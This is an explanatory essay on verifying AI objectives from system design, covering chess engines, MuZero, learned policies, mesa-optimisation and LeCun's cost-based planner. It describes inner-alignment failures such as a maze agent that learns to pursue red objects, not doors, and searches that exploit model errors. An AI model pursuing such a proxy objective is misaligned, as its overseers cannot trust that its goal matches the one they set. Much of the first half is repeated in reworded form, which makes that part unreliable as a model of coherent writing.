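# AI architectures designed to keep objectives explicit and inspectable

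## What it takes to read an AI's objective from its design

Some AI systems keep their objective in a separate part, such as a formula or a table of scores, which a person can read and which determines how the rest of the system picks its actions. Chess programs worked this way for decades. In most current AI, training instead adjusts the weights of a neural network, often billions of numbers, until the network's outputs score well. If the finished network aims at anything, that aim is spread over the weights, so nobody can look it up.

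This makes goal verification hard. Verifying a system's goal means inspecting the system itself, not only its past behaviour, to establish what outcome its actions are selected to bring about. Researchers have proposed several ways to make this possible again. One pairs a learned world model, which predicts the results of an action, with a written cost function, which gives each predicted outcome a number that the system tries to minimise. Another checks actions against a specification, a mathematical statement of which effects on the world are acceptable. A more speculative proposal is to look for a search process that training happened to produce inside an ordinary network, and edit the goal that the search works towards. What these proposals are meant to recover is easiest to see in chess, because chess programs once had a readable objective and lost it in stages.

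### Unpredictable moves and a known goal

A classical chess engine has code for the rules, a search through possible sequences of moves, and an evaluation function that scores the positions where the search stops. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was an engine of this type. Its programmers could not predict its moves. If they could, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. This might suggest that a system too capable to predict is also too capable to verify.

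*Vingean uncertainty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, shows why this does not follow. (The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a character much cleverer than himself.) In its example, an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal chess moves before every turn. If there are twenty legal moves, an observer with no insight can give each one 5 percent and still be well calibrated. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly the observer's probabilities. The observer then has the same expectations about both programs' next move, but expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose.

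Unexpected moves by Deep Blue and RandomBlue also have opposite implications. Deep Blue plays a move z only when its estimated value EU[z] is higher than EU[y] for every other move y. An unexpected move from Deep Blue is therefore evidence that the move is better than the observer thought, and the observer should expect the rest of the game to go worse for Deep Blue's opponent. An unexpected move from RandomBlue is a poor move selected by chance.

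The move probabilities are identical for the two programs, but the observer knows more about Deep Blue because they know how it chooses its moves. Knowing that the search ranked moves by how well they led towards winning positions was enough to tell Deep Blue's programmers its goal. (To predict that it would win, they also needed to know that it was good at chess, which has to be tested.) Anyone who has to approve a capable system is in the same position. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an agent that builds its own successor must approve the design without knowing the successor's exact outputs.

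### From Deep Blue to MuZero

Whether this works depends on how much of the engine was written by people. The table shows which parts are written and which are learned in four kinds of chess program.

| System | Rules used inside the search | Score of a finished game inside the search | Score of an unfinished position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | written | written | written, mostly by hand |
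| AlphaZero; Stockfish since version 16.1 | written | written | learned |
| MuZero | learned, apart from the legal moves in the current position | learned | learned |
| Network that imitates a teacher's moves | no search | none | none |

Deep Blue's evaluation function covered about 8,000 features of a position, and its designers set most of the values by hand. For each file (column), the machine looked up a score for the rooks that depended partly on what blocked the file and how close it was to the centre. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) gives the usual form of such a function, using the 2016 version of the open-source engine Stockfish as its example. A position s is represented by a list of handcrafted features φ(s), and each feature has a weight in a list w. The score, v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw, is the sum of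 the features multiplied by their weights.

Nobody can hold 8,000 numbers in mind, so "readable" here means only that a person can look up any entry and dispute it. Deep Blue's team did this when an analysis tool indicated that their hand-set weights for pawn shelter, the pawns that protect a king, were systematically too low. They raised the weights before the 1997 match, which they could do because pawn shelter had its own entry.

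AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues introduced, has no such entries. A neural network with weights θ takes in a position and puts out two things, (**p**, v) = f_θ(s), where **p** is a probability for each move and v is an estimate of the game's outcome. The program starts from random weights and plays against itself. When a game ends, the rules of chess score the final position as z = −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then adjusts θ to reduce

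l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the estimate v towards the real result. The second pulls the move probabilities towards **π**, the distribution over moves produced by the search, and the last keeps the weights small. A reader can still state in one sentence what v estimates and compare it with the results of games. But v isn't broken down into scores for separate features, so a reader who thinks the program undervalues pawn shelter has no score for it to correct.

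Stockfish has since made the same change. Its developers removed the handcrafted evaluation in Stockfish 16.1, in 2024. Stockfish 19, from 2026, scores positions with a single network. The developers trained it on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. In both AlphaZero and current Stockfish, though, people wrote the rules that the search uses. When a line of play reaches checkmate, handwritten code recognises it, and the search uses that result instead of the learned estimate.

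MuZero doesn't use that code either. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) built it from three learned functions, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. A representation function h turns the program's observations into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). A dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a candidate action and predicts a reward and the next hidden state, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). A prediction function f predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state, (**p**ᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). The search uses only these functions, and it scores a line of play by adding the predicted rewards along it to the predicted value at its end.

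Schrittwieser and colleagues list three ways AlphaZero's search relied on the rules of the game: to work out the next position, to rule out illegal moves, and to stop when the game was over. MuZero's search uses learned substitutes for all three, except that it can still check the real game for which moves are legal in the current position. The search can continue past a checkmate, where the network is expected to have learned to keep predicting the same value. Training requires only that the predictions made from the hidden states be accurate. In the paper's words, the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

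People still wrote MuZero's goal into its training games, which give a reward of −1, 0 or +1 at the last move. The search uses only predictions of that reward, computed from states that have no assigned meaning. Even so, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new state of the art on 57 Atari video games, for which AlphaZero's method would have needed a simulator. A designer who cares only about performance therefore has little reason to return to AlphaZero's design.

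### A policy with no separate objective

A network can also play chess without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish 16 to annotate positions from 10 million human games and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the annotations. They tried different prediction targets, and the choice of target affects how readable the objective is a good deal.

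In the action-value version, the network takes a position and a candidate move and predicts the win percentage that Stockfish would give that move, sorted into 128 bins. The program does this for each legal move and plays the one with the highest expected percentage. A reader can still inspect something like an objective, because each move gets a number with a stated meaning. In the behavioural-cloning version, the network takes only the position and outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves, and training rewards it for giving a high probability to the move Stockfish preferred. Its output contains no estimate of how the game will go. Someone could explain what its moves are for by pointing to Stockfish, which supplied the examples, but inspecting the network would not reveal this because it is a fact about the network's history.

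Policies of this kind can be strong. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, the move-predicting half of Leela Chess Zero's network, playing without search, reached a rating of 2292 on the Elo scale. That is level with their own best action-value network, at 2299. (The same action-value network scored 2895 in fast online games against humans, so ratings from different pools should not be compared.)

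Such a network may have stable tendencies that nobody wrote into it. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes earlier work on the internals of one of Leela's networks, which looked at puzzles with a single winning move. The middle layers often found the winning move, but the final layer then overrode it in favour of a safer one. No line of code or term in a formula expresses this apparent preference for safety, and researchers found it only by examining the network's internals.

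### Outer and inner alignment

The chess programs above all have a goal in their history, either a training score or a rule for who won, but whether the finished system pursues that goal is a separate question. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave this question the form it now usually takes. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search; the person who designed it did the optimising.

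A training algorithm is an optimiser, since it searches for network weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues' main idea is that the network it produces could be an optimiser too. Training might produce a network that runs its own search, with its own objective, because that is the best way to score well. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. Its objective is whichever one happened to produce good results in training, rather than one that somebody programmed.

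Two things can then go wrong. The first is a failure of outer alignment, the match between the stated objective, which the training algorithm uses, and what people want. Miłosz and colleagues provide an example from their attempt to improve a Leela network that plays without search. As a control, they trained one copy on chess puzzles alone. That copy showed the largest gains in tactical accuracy in the study, but it lost roughly 260 Elo points in games. By the Elo formula, that means an expected score of about 18 percent against an opponent at its old strength. Puzzle accuracy was a clear objective and training improved it, but it was the wrong objective for anyone who wanted a stronger player.

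Inner alignment is the match between the stated objective and the one the system pursues. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined agent that learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. In training, all the doors are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and training cannot favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may reliably go to the red objects. It would then have learned a different objective even though the stated one was fine, and no test in the original mazes would have revealed the difference.

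Goal verification has to include inspection, because one can always find an objective that fits past behaviour, and several may fit equally well. Even a bottle cap's behaviour fits the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Inspection has its own difficulty. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one. Their paper also does not try to settle the empirical question of how often real networks contain a learned search.

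### The four checks

Most designs that aim for a readable objective have the same core. In state s, the system considers possible actions a, uses a world model M to predict the outcome M(s, a), and takes the action for which the cost C(M(s, a)) is lowest. For a chess engine, M is the rules of the game and C is the evaluation with its sign reversed. One can test whether such a design allows goal verification with four checks: location, meaning, control and pressure.

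A design meets the location criterion if a reviewer can identify a part, C, that states the objective. Deep Blue meets this criterion, but the move-imitating network does not. MuZero falls in between because it has identifiable reward and value outputs, but these are learned predictions, and the statement they were trained to match is outside the system.

The terms of an objective have meaning if they track the things they name. If the cost C contains a term for "queen lost", that term has to go up when the queen is lost and at no other time. Whether it does depends on the world model as much as on the cost. MuZero's hidden states have no entry for a queen, so someone who wanted to add a rule about queens to its search would have to train another component to detect one and then show that it worked.

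For control, the question is whether the system's actions follow from the stated objective or from some other learned part. MuZero is a good illustration. At each step of its search it follows the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)) · k.

Q is the average value found so far for that action, N counts how often the search has tried it, k is a slowly growing factor, and P is the learned policy's prior probability for the action. So both the predicted reward and a habit learned in training steer the search. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how much this habit matters. They trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three small tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout), then removed the policy's influence so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. Using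 the learned model, this search had some success on the pole task and failed completely on the other two.

Pressure is the question of whether meaning and control survive a strong search for low-cost plans. It needs a separate check because a model that is accurate for almost all plans may be badly wrong about a few. If some of those errors make a plan's cost look lower than it is, a search for the lowest-cost plan will tend to find them. Consistent with this concern, He et al. found that MuZero's value predictions were least accurate for the action sequences its own policy was least likely to choose, which are the ones a freer search would explore. They conclude that the policy helped by keeping the search where the model could be trusted. This is a problem for a verifier, since it suggests that MuZero holds up under pressure partly because the stated objective does not have full control.

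To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues also replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model, which made their test harsher than normal operation. Schrittwieser and colleagues had a more favourable result in Go, where MuZero performed as well as a search with the true rules even with 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. I would not count the Go result as a pass for the model, though, because the policy guided that search too.

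## What it takes to read an AI's objective from its design

Some AI systems keep their objective in a separate part, such as a formula or a table of scores, that a person can read and that the rest of the system uses to choose its actions. Chess programs worked this way for decades. In most current AI, training instead adjusts the weights of a neural network, often billions of numbers, until the network's outputs score well. Any objective the trained network may have is spread across those weights, so nobody can look it up.

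This makes goal verification hard. Goal verification means inspecting a system, and not only its past behaviour, to establish what outcome its actions are selected to bring about. Researchers have proposed several ways to make it possible again. One is to pair a learned world model with a written cost function. The world model predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action, and the cost function gives each predicted outcome a number that the system tries to minimise. Another is to check actions against a specification, a mathematical statement of which effects on the world are acceptable. A more speculative proposal is to take an ordinary trained network, look for a search process that training happened to produce inside it, and edit that search's goal. Chess programs are the clearest example of what these proposals are meant to recover, because these programs had a readable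 objective and lost it in stages.

### Unpredictable moves and a known goal

A classical chess engine has code for the rules, a search that looks ahead along possible sequences of moves, and an evaluation function that scores the positions where the search stops. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was an engine of this type. Its programmers could not predict its moves. If they could, they would have been able to play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. This might suggest that people cannot verify a system that is too capable for them to predict.

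Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, shows that an observer can predict the same moves from two programs and still expect opposite results. In his example, the observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal chess moves before every turn. If there are twenty legal moves and the observer has no insight into which one Deep Blue will choose, giving each a probability of 5 percent is well calibrated. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. The observer's predictions for any single turn are therefore the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose.

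Deep Blue plays a move z only when its estimated value EU[z] is higher than EU[y] for every other move y. An unexpected move from Deep Blue is therefore evidence that the move is better than the observer thought, and its opponent should expect the rest of the game to go worse. When RandomBlue makes an unexpected move, it is just a poor move chosen by chance.

The move probabilities are identical for the two programs, so the observer's extra knowledge about Deep Blue must come from knowing how it chooses. Its programmers knew that the search ranked moves by how well they led towards winning positions, and that was enough to know the goal. To predict that it would win, they also needed to know that it was good at chess, which they had to learn by testing. Anyone who has to approve a capable system is in the same position. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that an agent building its own successor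 must approve the design without knowing the successor's exact outputs.

### From Deep Blue to MuZero

How much we can know about an engine in this way depends on how much of it people wrote. The table shows which parts are written by people and which are learned in four kinds of chess program.

| System | Rules used inside the search | Score of a finished game inside the search | Score of an unfinished position |
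|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | written | written | written, mostly by hand |
| AlphaZero; Stockfish since version 16.1 | written | written | learned |
| MuZero | learned, apart from the legal moves in the current position | learned | learned |
| Network that imitates a teacher's moves | no search | none | none |

Deep Blue's evaluation function covered about 8,000 features of a position, and its designers set most of the values by hand. For each file (column) of the board, the machine looked up a score for the rooks that depended on factors such as what blocked the file and how close it was to the centre. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual form of such a function, using the 2016 version of the open-source engine Stockfish as an example. A position s is represented by a list of handcrafted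 features φ(s), each with a weight in a list w, and the score is v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

Nobody can hold 8,000 numbers in mind, so "readable" here means only that a person can look up any entry and dispute it. Deep Blue had a separate entry for pawn shelter, the pawns that protect a king. When an analysis tool indicated that the team's hand-set weights for it were systematically too low, they were able to raise them before the 1997 match.

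AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues introduced, has no such entries. A neural network with weights θ takes in a position and puts out two things, (**p**, v) = f_θ(s), where **p** is a probability for each move and v is an estimate of the game's outcome. The program starts from random weights and plays against itself. When a game ends, the rules of chess score the final position as z = −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then adjusts θ to reduce

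l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the estimate v towards the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities towards **π**, the distribution over moves that the search produced, and the last keeps the weights small. A reader can still state in one sentence what v estimates and compare it with the results of games. But v is not broken down into scores for each feature of the position, so a reader who thinks the program undervalues pawn shelter has no score to correct.

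Stockfish made the same change in 2024, when its developers removed the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1. Stockfish 19, from 2026, scores positions with a single network. The developers trained it on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. But in both AlphaZero and current Stockfish, people wrote the rules that the search uses. When a line of play reaches checkmate, handwritten code recognises it, and the search doesn't use the learned estimate.

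MuZero does without that code too. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions. A representation function h turns the program's observations into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). A dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a candidate action and predicts a reward and the next hidden state, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). A prediction function f predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state, (**p**ᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). The search uses only these functions, and scores a line of play by adding the predicted rewards along it to the predicted value at its end.

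According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the next position, rule out illegal moves, and stop when the game was over. MuZero's search uses learned substitutes for all three, except that it can check the real game for which moves are legal in the current position. The search can continue past a checkmate, and the design relies on the network having learned to keep predicting the same value from there. The only requirement training places on the hidden states is that the predictions made from them are accurate. In the paper's words, the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

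People still wrote MuZero's goal into its training games, which give a reward of −1, 0 or +1 at the last move. But the search uses only predictions of that reward, computed from states that have no assigned meaning. Even so, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new state of the art on 57 Atari video games, for which AlphaZero's method would have needed a simulator. A designer who cares only about performance therefore has little reason to return to AlphaZero's method.

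### A policy with no separate objective

A network can also play chess without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish 16 to annotate positions from 10 million human games and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the annotations. They tried different prediction targets, and the choice strongly affects how readable the network's objective is.

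In the action-value version, the network takes a position and a candidate move and predicts the win percentage Stockfish would give that move, sorted into 128 bins. The program does this for each legal move and plays the one with the highest expected percentage. Something like an objective is still readable here, because each move gets a number with a stated meaning. In the behavioural-cloning version, the network takes only the position and outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves, and training raises the probability of the move Stockfish preferred. The output contains no estimate of how the game will go. Someone could explain what the moves are for by pointing to Stockfish, which supplied the examples, but nobody could discover that part of the network's history by inspecting the network.

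Policies of this kind can be strong. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, the move-predicting part of Leela Chess Zero's network, playing without search, reached a rating of 2292 on the Elo scale. That is level with their own best action-value network, at 2299. (The same action-value network scored 2895 in fast online games against humans, so ratings from different pools are not comparable.)

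Such a network may have stable tendencies that nobody wrote into it. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes earlier work on the internals of one of Leela's networks. On puzzles with a single winning move, the middle layers often found that move, but the final layer then overrode it in favour of a safer one. No line of code or term in a formula expresses this apparent preference for safety, and researchers found it only by examining the network's internals.

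### Outer and inner alignment

Each of the chess programs described above was developed using a goal, either a training score or a rule for who won, but that doesn't settle whether the finished system pursues it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave this question the form it now usually takes. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because the search for a design that works was done by the person who designed it, not by the cap.

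A training algorithm is an optimiser, since it searches for network weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues' main idea is that the network it produces could be an optimiser too. The network might score best by running a search of its own, with its own objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. Its objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, rather than one that somebody programmed.

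Two things can then go wrong. The first is a failure of outer alignment, the match between the stated objective, which the training algorithm uses, and what people want. In one example, Miłosz and colleagues set out to improve a Leela network that plays chess without search, and as a control they trained one copy on puzzles alone. That copy showed the largest gains in tactical accuracy in the study, but it lost roughly 260 Elo points in actual play, which by the Elo formula means an expected score of about 18 percent against an opponent at its old strength. Puzzle accuracy was a clear objective, and training improved it, but it was the wrong objective for making a stronger player.

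Inner alignment is the match between the stated objective and the one the system really pursues. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined agent that is trained to navigate mazes and rewarded for reaching a door. In training, all the doors are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may reliably go to the red objects. The stated objective was fine, but the agent had learned a different one that no test in the original mazes would have revealed.

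Goal verification has to include inspection because one can always fit an objective to past behaviour, and several objectives may fit equally well. Even a bottle cap can be given the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with inspection too. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Whether ordinary trained networks contain a learned search at all is an empirical question.

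### The four checks

Testing whether a design allows goal verification takes four checks: location, meaning, control and pressure. They are easiest to state for a planner. In state s, the planner considers possible actions a, uses a world model M to predict the outcome M(s, a) of each, and takes the action with the lowest cost C(M(s, a)). In a chess engine, M is the rules of the game, the search allows for the opponent's best replies, and C is the engine's evaluation score for the position with its sign reversed.

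A design passes the location test if one of its parts states the objective, so that a reviewer can point to C. Deep Blue passes and the move-imitating network fails. MuZero is in between because its reward and value outputs are identifiable, but they are learned predictions of a score that people wrote down outside the system.

To read an AI's objective from its design, the terms of the objective must track the things they name. If the cost C contains a term for "queen lost", that term has to increase when the queen disappears from the board and at no other time. Whether it does depends on the world model as much as on the cost. MuZero's hidden states have no entry for a queen, so someone who wanted to add a rule about queens to its search would have to train another component to detect one and then verify that it worked.

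For control, the question is whether the system's actions follow from the stated objective or from some other learned part. MuZero is a good illustration. At each step of its search it follows the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · k · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average value found so far for that action, N is the number of times the search has tried it, k is a slowly growing factor, and P is the probability the learned policy gives the action before the search. So both the predicted reward and the policy learned in training steer the search. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how much the policy matters. They trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three small tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout), then removed the policy's influence so that the search treated all actions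 as equally promising. Using the learned model, this search had some success on the pole task and failed completely on the other two.

The test of pressure is whether meaning and control survive a strong search for low-cost plans. This needs a separate check because a search does not sample plans evenly. A model that is accurate for almost all plans may be badly wrong about a few, and if some of those errors make a plan's predicted cost too low, a search for the lowest-cost plan will tend to find them. This fits what He and colleagues found in MuZero, whose value predictions were least accurate for the action sequences it was least likely to take, which are the ones a freer search would explore. The researchers conclude that the policy helped by keeping the search where the model was more accurate. That is awkward for a verifier, since it suggests that MuZero holds up under pressure partly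 because the predicted reward does not have full control.

He et al. also replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model to isolate the model's contribution, which made their test harsher than normal operation. Schrittwieser et al. had a more favourable result in Go, where MuZero performed as well as a search with the true rules, even with 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times what it had in training. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Even the Go result is probably not clear evidence that the model is good enough by itself, because the policy was guiding that search too.

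### The chess engine as a model answer

A classical chess engine such as Deep Blue comes close to meeting all the criteria. Its objective is easy to locate because the score for a finished game and the evaluation function are both in the code.

The score for a finished game has an exact meaning, because the engine's world model is the rules of chess and its test for checkmate succeeds precisely when there is a checkmate. The other terms are less exact. "King safety" is the designers' estimate of something that tends to go with winning. Even the unit of the score is a convention: +1 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn, but since Stockfish 15.1 it has stood for a certain likelihood of winning. This matters less because the engine replaces its estimates with the real result wherever the search can reach it. In endings that Deep Blue had in its databases, the known result came first in the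 score and the evaluation function only broke ties.

Deep Blue nearly passes on control. It normally played the move its search ranked highest, but it also had a hand-made opening book of about 4,000 positions and a database of 700,000 grandmaster games that gave a bonus to moves strong players had chosen. Sometimes the bonus was so large that the machine could play the move at once, without searching. People wrote these parts and anyone could read them, but a reviewer who had read only the evaluation function would have explained those moves wrongly. The check therefore has to cover every route by which the system can choose an action.

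On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second, which puts severe pressure on the engine's world model and evaluation function. Since the rules in the code are the true rules, the search has no errors in the world model to exploit, but it could exploit errors in the evaluation function. Silver and colleagues note that the raw score is accurate only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending. If a search stopped just after its queen took a defended pawn, the score would include the captured pawn but not the coming loss of the queen. Classical engines therefore play out the captures before they score a position. Learned evaluations also seem to remain reliable under search in ordinary play, provided that the rules are written into the code. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero's value network was rated 1992 without a tree search, and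 the full program was rated 2470 with 400 simulations per move. Averages like these can hide rare failures, and attacks on strong Go programs have exposed some.

Much of this good result is due to chess itself. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. The engine's world model contains only the state of the game, and its only actions are chess moves. A system that acts in the wider world has no exact rules to plan with, and no written test for a good outcome as reliable as an engine's test for checkmate. For such a system, most of the work will probably be on meaning and pressure.

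Passing all four checks shows what a design's goal is. Whether that goal is good is the problem of outer alignment, which requires a judgement about what people want. If someone swapped the scores for winning and losing throughout Deep Blue's code, the engine would look for the quickest way to get its own king checkmated, and it would pass the checks as well as the original.

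## Building a planner from a learned world model and written costs

Nobody can write rules for a kitchen or a warehouse as exact as those of chess. A designer can instead train a neural network to predict how the world responds to actions, and keep the objective in code. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and, at the time, Meta, proposed the best-known design of this kind in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022).

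LeCun presents the design as a way to make AI safe as well as capable. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he asks for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." Fine-tuning is further training that changes a network's weights so that it tends to behave as its developers want, but it leaves no rule that anyone can read. In his design, the safety rules would be terms of the objective, and the system would apply them to every plan it considers.

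### The modules

LeCun divides the agent into the modules below. He specifies that the intrinsic cost is fixed and the critic learns. For the other modules, the last column follows an online summary, JEPA Wiki's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

| Module | What it does | Trained or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings | trained |
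| World model | fills in what the sensors missed and predicts the results of proposed actions | trained |
| Actor | proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest cost | trained |
| Intrinsic cost | gives each state a number for its immediate "discomfort" | fixed |
| Critic | estimates the intrinsic cost that will follow later | trained |
| Short-term memory | stores states and the costs that went with them | storage only |
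| Configurator | adjusts the other modules for the task at hand | trained |

To choose an action, the agent first estimates the current state from perception. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. The two cost modules score those states, and LeCun calls the total the energy. The actor revises its proposal to lower the energy, then sends the first action, or first few actions, to the motors.

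Every module is differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change in its input would change its output. The actor can therefore work backwards from the energy, through the world model, to calculate how to change each action to lower the energy. If the actions are discrete, like chess moves, it can use dynamic programming instead.

People specify the agent's purpose in the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests low energy for a legged robot when it is standing up or has a full battery, and high energy when it is near extreme heat or wielding a dangerous tool. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as things to penalise. Some of LeCun's other examples are much harder to code, such as low energy when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans. Critics of the design doubt that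 anyone knows how to write such a term.

The planner can only look a limited distance ahead, so the critic estimates the costs that come later. For example, a plan that covers ten seconds can't account for a battery that will run out in an hour. The system trains the critic on past states from memory to predict the intrinsic costs that followed them. AlphaZero similarly used a learned value to estimate the outcomes of games that its search had not played to the end.

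The intrinsic cost in LeCun's design is fixed only in the sense that training never changes it. The configurator, which is itself a trained module, can modulate the intrinsic cost to produce different behaviour at different times, and can point the critic at a subgoal. A reviewer who has read the intrinsic cost's code therefore still needs to know what settings the configurator can give it.

### Planning as a minimisation

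In his later lectures LeCun divides the objective in another way, into a task cost and guardrail costs. The task cost measures how far the agent is from its current goal. Guardrail costs are terms that rule out unsafe outcomes whatever the task is, and LeCun calls them "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety". Let o₀ be the current observation, Enc the perception module, and Pred the world model. The predicted states are

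s₀ = Enc(o₀), s_{t+1} = Pred(s_t, a_t),

and the planner chooses the actions a₀, …, a_T that minimise

C_task(s_{T+1}) + Σ_{t=1}^{T+1} C_guard(s_t).

The task cost applies only to the last state, since the robot's distance from its goal along the way doesn't usually matter. The guardrail cost has to apply to every predicted state. Otherwise, the robot could drive through a forbidden area without incurring any guardrail cost, as long as it left by the end of the plan. In the 2022 modules, the guardrails would belong to the intrinsic cost, because they are immutable, and the critic would add a term for what happens after the last predicted state.

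After acting, the agent observes the world again and repeats the whole calculation. Engineers call this model-predictive control, and LeCun says his planning loop is identical to it. Since the 1950s, control engineers have used models that predict the next state, but they usually derived them from known physics, whereas in LeCun's design a network learns the model.

The formula gives one predicted result for each action. To allow for several, LeCun adds a latent variable z, which represents whatever the agent cannot know in advance, so the prediction becomes Pred(s_t, a_t, z_t). Different values of z give different futures. For a driver approaching an intersection, one value might correspond to the other car stopping and another to it driving on. The planner can sample many values and minimise either the average cost or the cost of the worst future it finds.

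### A warehouse robot with three plans

Suppose a warehouse robot has to take a package to a packing station. Its world model predicts how long each of three routes will take and how likely the robot is to touch a person on the way. The designer writes the cost as time in seconds plus w times the probability of contact, where w is a weight the designer chooses.

| Plan | Time | Probability of contact | Cost with w = 100 | Cost with w = 1,000 | Within a limit of 0.01? |
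|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 0.05 | **15** | 60 | no |
| B | 16 s | 0.001 | 16.1 | **17** | yes (fastest) |
| C | 30 s | 0 | 30 | 30 | yes |

The weight w is the maximum number of seconds the robot should lose to avoid one contact. With w = 100, the planner selects plan A, which leads to contact with someone on one trip in twenty. With w = 1,000, it selects plan B. The planner switches from A to B when w is about 122 and from B to C when w is 14,000, so the designer doesn't need a precise figure to get plan B. But a designer who picked 100 because it looked like a large number would build a robot that regularly runs into people, even though the code is easy to read.

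The alternative is a hard constraint, where the planner discards every plan whose probability of contact exceeds 0.01 and takes the fastest of the rest. This also selects plan B. The two methods can select different plans when circumstances change. Suppose an order is urgent and the configurator makes each second count ten times as much. With w = 1,000, the costs become 150 for A, 161 for B and 300 for C, and the planner chooses A again. The hard constraint still excludes A, however urgent the order is. This is a strong reason to prefer a constraint for a rule that should hold whatever the task.

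Constraints also have drawbacks. If the aisles are crowded and every route exceeds the limit, the designer has to supply a fallback such as stopping. A planner with only a constraint also ignores differences in risk below the limit. Given one route that takes 16 seconds with a contact probability of 0.009 and another that takes 16.5 seconds with a probability of 0.0001, it selects the riskier one to save half a second. With the penalty at w = 1,000, the routes have costs of 25 and 16.6, so the planner selects the safer one. And a limit on each trip does not limit the total number of contacts. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day, each with a contact probability of 0.001, will average one contact a day. A sensible designer would probably use both a hard limit and a penalty on the risk below it.

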